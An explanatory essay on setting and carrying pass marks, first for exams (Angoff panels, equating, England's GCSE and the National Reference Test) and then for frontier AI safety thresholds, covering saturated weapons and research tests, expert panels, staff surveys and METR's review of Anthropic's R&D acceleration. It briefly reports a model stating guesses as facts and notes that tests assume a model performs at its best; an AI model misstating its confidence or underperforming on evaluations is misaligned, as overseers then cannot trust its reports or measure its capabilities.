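4. The average of these totals is the cut score. Panels often discuss their disagreements and look at real results before giving final estimates.

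Suppose a company wants to let AI systems answer clients' questions about workbooks without a human check, and asks five experts to set the pass mark on a 20-criterion rubric. One expert gives a borderline system a 90% chance of meeting each of ten criteria, 75% for each of six and 50% for each of the other four, which adds up to 15.5. The other experts' totals are 14.5, 16, 16.5 and 17.5. The average is 16, or 80%, with a standard error of 0.5, so another panel of similar experts could have chosen 15 or 17.

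If a new panel set the cut score every year, the standard would vary by about that much. Testing programs therefore usually set a cut score once and carry it to later versions by equating. If a later version is one point harder for the borderline candidate, the cut score drops one point to 15 to keep the standard the same.

### Carrying 80% to a harder rubric

In the example of five systems scored on two rubrics, systems C, D and E pass an 80% mark on the old rubric, and A and B fail. The highest score on the new rubric is 74%, from system E. If the team kept the 80% mark for the new rubric, no system would pass.

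The straight line through A and C gives a better pass mark. Each new point is worth 1.08 old ones, so the 20 old points between A's 60% and the old pass mark of 80% are worth about 18.6 new points. Adding these to A's new score of 20% gives a new pass mark of about 39%. With that mark, C, D and E pass and A and B fail, as before.

The curve that worked better near the ceiling gives a threshold of 35%. A system that scored 37% would reach the threshold under this conversion but not under the other, and even with 300 independent criteria, its score would have a standard error of 2.8 points. The team has to decide whether it is worse to set the threshold too low or too high. The lower figure is the cautious choice if reaching the threshold triggers safeguards, but the higher figure is if reaching it allows the system to work unsupervised.

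On the same curve, 80% on the new rubric corresponds to 98% on the old one, so keeping the threshold at 80% would raise the requirement from 80% to 98% on the old rubric. A company choosing spreadsheet software would just be slower to adopt some useful systems. If the mark were a safety threshold, none of C, D and E would get the safeguards that the old rubric would have required.

Equating preserves the old standard but can't show that the standard suits the new criteria. If the new rubric also rewards questioning the client's assumptions, a panel should repeat the Angoff steps with the new rubric. A result near 39% would support the conversion, but a result of 55% would mean that the experts now expect more, and the company should announce the higher mark as a change of policy.

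### England's exam grades and an outside check

Equating needs common items or common test-takers, and some exams have neither. One example is the GCSE, which students in England take at 16. Exam boards write new papers every year and release the old ones, so they can't reuse secret questions to link one year to the next.

The regulator, Ofqual, has instead relied on "comparable outcomes". If this year's students did about as well in tests at age 11 as earlier students did, about the same share of them should get each grade. Exam boards use these predictions to set grade boundaries, and senior examiners check students' work close to each boundary. This prevents a hard paper from lowering everyone's grades. But if teaching improves between ages 11 and 16, the prediction stays the same, and higher boundaries can cancel out the gain.

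The National Reference Test provides evidence of such gains from outside the exams. Burge and Benson (2026) describe its method in *National Reference Test results digest 2026*. In 2017, the first year of the current GCSEs in English and math, analysts calculated the share of students who reached each of three GCSE grades, then found the ability level that the same share of the test's sample exceeded. Each year, a new sample takes a test with the same structure. The analysts use repeated questions and an item response model to put every year's results on one scale, then count how many students exceed the 2017 levels.

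More than 13,500 students took the test in 2026. Ofqual's *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (2026) gives these results, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Subject and grade | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Math, grade 7 and above | 19.9% (18.6–21.2) | 23.9% (22.6–25.2) |
| Math, grade 4 and above | 70.7% (69.3–72.1) | 71.6% (70.2–73.0) |
| English, grade 7 and above | 16.8% (15.6–18.0) | 17.6% (16.4–18.9) |
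| English, grade 4 and above | 69.9% (68.3–71.5) | 66.1% (64.6–67.6) |

Ofqual judged the rise in math at grade 7 to be genuine and told exam boards to take it into account. The boundaries for grades 5 to 9 were lower than they would otherwise have been, and slightly more students got high grades.

Ofqual used judgment as well as statistics to make the decision. Results tend to dip when an exam is new and recover as teachers get used to it, so part of the rise since 2017 may be recovery. Ofqual expects this effect to have passed by 2019, and the rise since then is only 1.3 points, which could occur by chance with two samples of this size. Ofqual had declined to act on significant increases in 2019, 2024 and 2025, but acted in 2026 because the improvement had lasted.

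It made no change in English, on the grounds that the fall at grade 4 was not yet a clear and sustained trend. That is debatable, because in Burge and Benson's figures the share at grade 4 was 3.0 to 4.8 points below the 2017 level in every year from 2022 to 2026. Students reported trying less hard on the test than in 2017, but Ofqual's analysis found that this explained only part of the fall.

The analysts dropped two English questions from the link in 2026, one because markers had applied a different standard and the other because recent news may have influenced the answers.

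AI evaluators could copy much of this design. A separate body would keep a small set of tasks private, run them on every new generation of systems and report the share above a fixed level. Ofqual also publishes its principles for acting on the results, which include treating rises and falls alike. Its caution would be harder to copy, because waiting two years for a trend does little harm when the decision is about grade boundaries, but decisions about a safety threshold may have to be made sooner.

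### What a test can rule out

A frontier safety policy lists the capabilities that would make an AI model dangerous and the safeguards its developer will apply once a model has them. One threshold in Anthropic's policy covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. A higher threshold covers models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds.

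No developer can have a model make a weapon to see whether it succeeds. Developers use easier tasks instead, and the argument runs like this:

1. Any model that could do the dangerous task would score above a certain mark on the easier test.
2. This model scored below the mark.
3. Therefore, it can't do the dangerous task.

A score above the mark doesn't support the opposite conclusion, because a model may manage the easier test and still fail the dangerous task. A test that is harder than the dangerous task works the other way round:

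| Test | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Easier than the dangerous task | Supports "not capable" | Supports neither conclusion |
| Harder than the dangerous task | Supports neither conclusion | Supports "capable" |

Suppose the easier test has 20 items of difficulty 0 and the dangerous task has a difficulty of 3, all with a discrimination of 1. A model with a 50% chance of passing the dangerous task would score 15 or less on the easier test only about once in 500 attempts, so a score of 15 is strong evidence that a model's chance is below 50%. A score of 19 is very little evidence either way, because a model with a 27% chance of passing the dangerous task gets exactly 19 on 21% of attempts at the easier test, and a model with a 73% chance gets it on 25%.

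The argument also requires that the model performs as well as it can, that the testers have given it suitable tools and instructions, and that the scoring doesn't reject correct work. The argument's first step is the hardest to check, because the experts who choose the mark have to imagine a model that is only just able to replace a weapons expert. Examiners have met thousands of borderline students, but nobody has seen such a model.

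A saturated test can no longer show that a model is below the threshold. The developer can then assume the model has crossed it and apply the safeguards, or look for other evidence that it hasn't.

### Saturated safety tests and their replacements

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the model's tests at its release in September, starts with the lower weapons threshold. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks with a mark of 0.80, and 0.58 on a virology quiz where human experts average 0.221. Anthropic says it can't be confident whether the model is over the threshold, and it applies the safeguards. Saturation does little harm here, because a better test could only show that the safeguards were unnecessary.

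The same card reports a test of whether a model can run a campaign to manipulate public opinion. A version of the model without safeguards scored in the range associated with Anthropic's higher risk tier. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and its targets were simulated people. That is the right reading of a test used to rule out a capability, but it leaves open whether the model can run such a campaign.

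Automated tests of AI research skill have lost their value too. *Section 2*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model beat the best human performance on every task in the suite. By September, Anthropic no longer gave such results much weight in its decisions and didn't run the suite on Mythos 5.1.

Instead of the suite, Anthropic relied mainly on the experience of its own staff, who had used the model every day before its release. The model did not seem close to replacing senior researchers. It often stated guesses as facts and failed to verify important claims. Anthropic supported this judgment with a harder test, a trend index and internal measures of how much AI was speeding up its research.

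In the harder test, CoBench, a model gets a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to identify the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. A judge model uses a rubric to compare the answer with the real cause. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, so a lower score is evidence that a model can't replace them.

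Anthropic kept the 85% threshold in September although it had added some problems to the set since its August risk report. The card says that scores from the two sets aren't directly comparable but that the additions probably had little effect. If the larger set includes all the earlier problems, Anthropic could check this by calculating each model's score on those problems alone.

It did run such a check on the virology quiz after rewriting the software to suit newer models:

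| Model | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Anthropic considers these differences unimportant, and they are with a threshold of 0.221. But the two models swapped order between versions, so with a threshold of 0.57, Opus 5 would have passed only on the old version and Mythos 5 only on the new one. Even a change that looks harmless can reverse decisions when scores are close to the threshold.

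The best example of keeping a threshold in place is a test in which models predict and design the function of RNA sequences. Anthropic found that two new measures separated recent models better than the original ones. It now reports the new measures but still applies its thresholds, which come from the scores of 57 human participants, to the original ones. Anthropic can therefore distinguish new models without changing what counts as notable.

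### How good the replacements are as measurements

For the higher weapons threshold, Anthropic also asked experts to plan attacks with the model's help and rate its usefulness from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet rated a model as equal to a world-leading specialist.

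Anthropic has a sound reason for using such panels. According to its card, automated tests are bounded and designed to bring out particular skills, so they may miss both a general gain in research productivity and the difficulty of using a model in a real laboratory. The experts found faults that no quiz would have shown, such as overoptimistic plans and invented estimates of yield. But with so few raters, changing the panel could shift the median as much as a new model does.

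Staff surveys are weaker evidence. In April, Anthropic's technical staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, while Anthropic estimated that the overall pace of its progress had less than doubled. The two estimates measure different things, since coding faster doesn't make a long training run finish sooner. METR, whose comments appear in the September card, suspects that the staff's estimates were too high. METR (2026) had already criticized the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that it provided little evidence about overall risk.

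The trend index is the Anthropic ECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its error is published, but it is large. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00, which includes the scores of both Opus 5 (160.73) and Mythos 5 (159.46). Some of the error probably affects all three models alike, so comparisons between them may be more precise than the intervals imply, but the index can't support fine distinctions between successive models.

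The replacements differ most in who can repeat them:

| Evidence | Who could repeat it | What we know about its error |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' ratings | Another panel with access to the model | Raters of one model can disagree widely |
| CoBench | Anthropic, or outsiders it lets in | The set of problems has changed |
| Staff survey | Anthropic | Probably biased upward, by an unknown amount |
| Anthropic ECI | Anthropic; Epoch AI publishes its own index | Published intervals, wider than the gaps between recent models |
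| Staff's daily experience | Anthropic | No published estimate |

The saturated task suite was easier to repeat than most of these and gave precise results, but Anthropic could only use it to answer an easier question than the one that mattered. Anthropic now relies on less precise evidence that does address the right question. This is reasonable for a company deciding what to do next, but it is worse for outsiders, who used to be able to compare a score with a threshold and now have to trust a judgment.

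*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that would be easier to audit, including trials that compare people working with and without AI, records of how researchers spend their time, and how research spending is split between people and computing. Each has weaknesses, so the paper recommends using several together and sharing the sensitive ones only with auditors or governments. Trials would address the main fault of the surveys by measuring what people produce instead of what they think they produce, but trials take much more effort.

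### Anthropic's AI research threshold

The hardest of these judgments concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's policy sets two ways to reach this threshold. One is a model that can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the second route applies if Anthropic either observes or expects such a doubling.

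In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration in research progress at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less certain. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator. No measure of research progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "about 2" would have been more informative.

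METR's staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this conclusion:

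| Analysis of the capability index | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It also had evidence beyond the index, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster.

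The threshold of 2 lies well inside the interval, so we can't tell from the index whether Anthropic has crossed it. The estimate depends as much on the choice of analysis as on the data. *Overview*, from the same online summary of the April card, reports that an earlier estimate for Mythos Preview varied from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on the date chosen for the start of the acceleration. Calling progress "twice as fast" also assumes that equal steps on the index are equal gains in capability, which hasn't been tested.

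On November 10, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It reached this conclusion from the general pace of its progress and the models it expects to build, not from how its existing models had performed. A day earlier, in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that the new model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing about the direction of the company's research.

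A good argument for acting on expectations is that a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admits that it has previously noticed an acceleration only in hindsight. A rule that required an observed doubling, with an interval entirely above 2, could trigger safeguards long after the company needed them.

Critics object to the timing and the secrecy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who concluded from the November assessment that Anthropic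 had crossed it by then. The filing doesn't specify which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

The consequences are also less definite than those of a new grade boundary. The policy's plans for this stage include recording all critical AI development work, using AI to watch for suspicious behavior by people and models, and having outsiders review risk reports. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

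Nobody can know how far off a company's expectation is when the company announces it, but the error can be measured later. Anthropic showed METR forecasts for a future model during the assessment. Once that model exists, METR could compare the forecasts with the results and publish how far off they were, even if Anthropic kept the underlying numbers secret.
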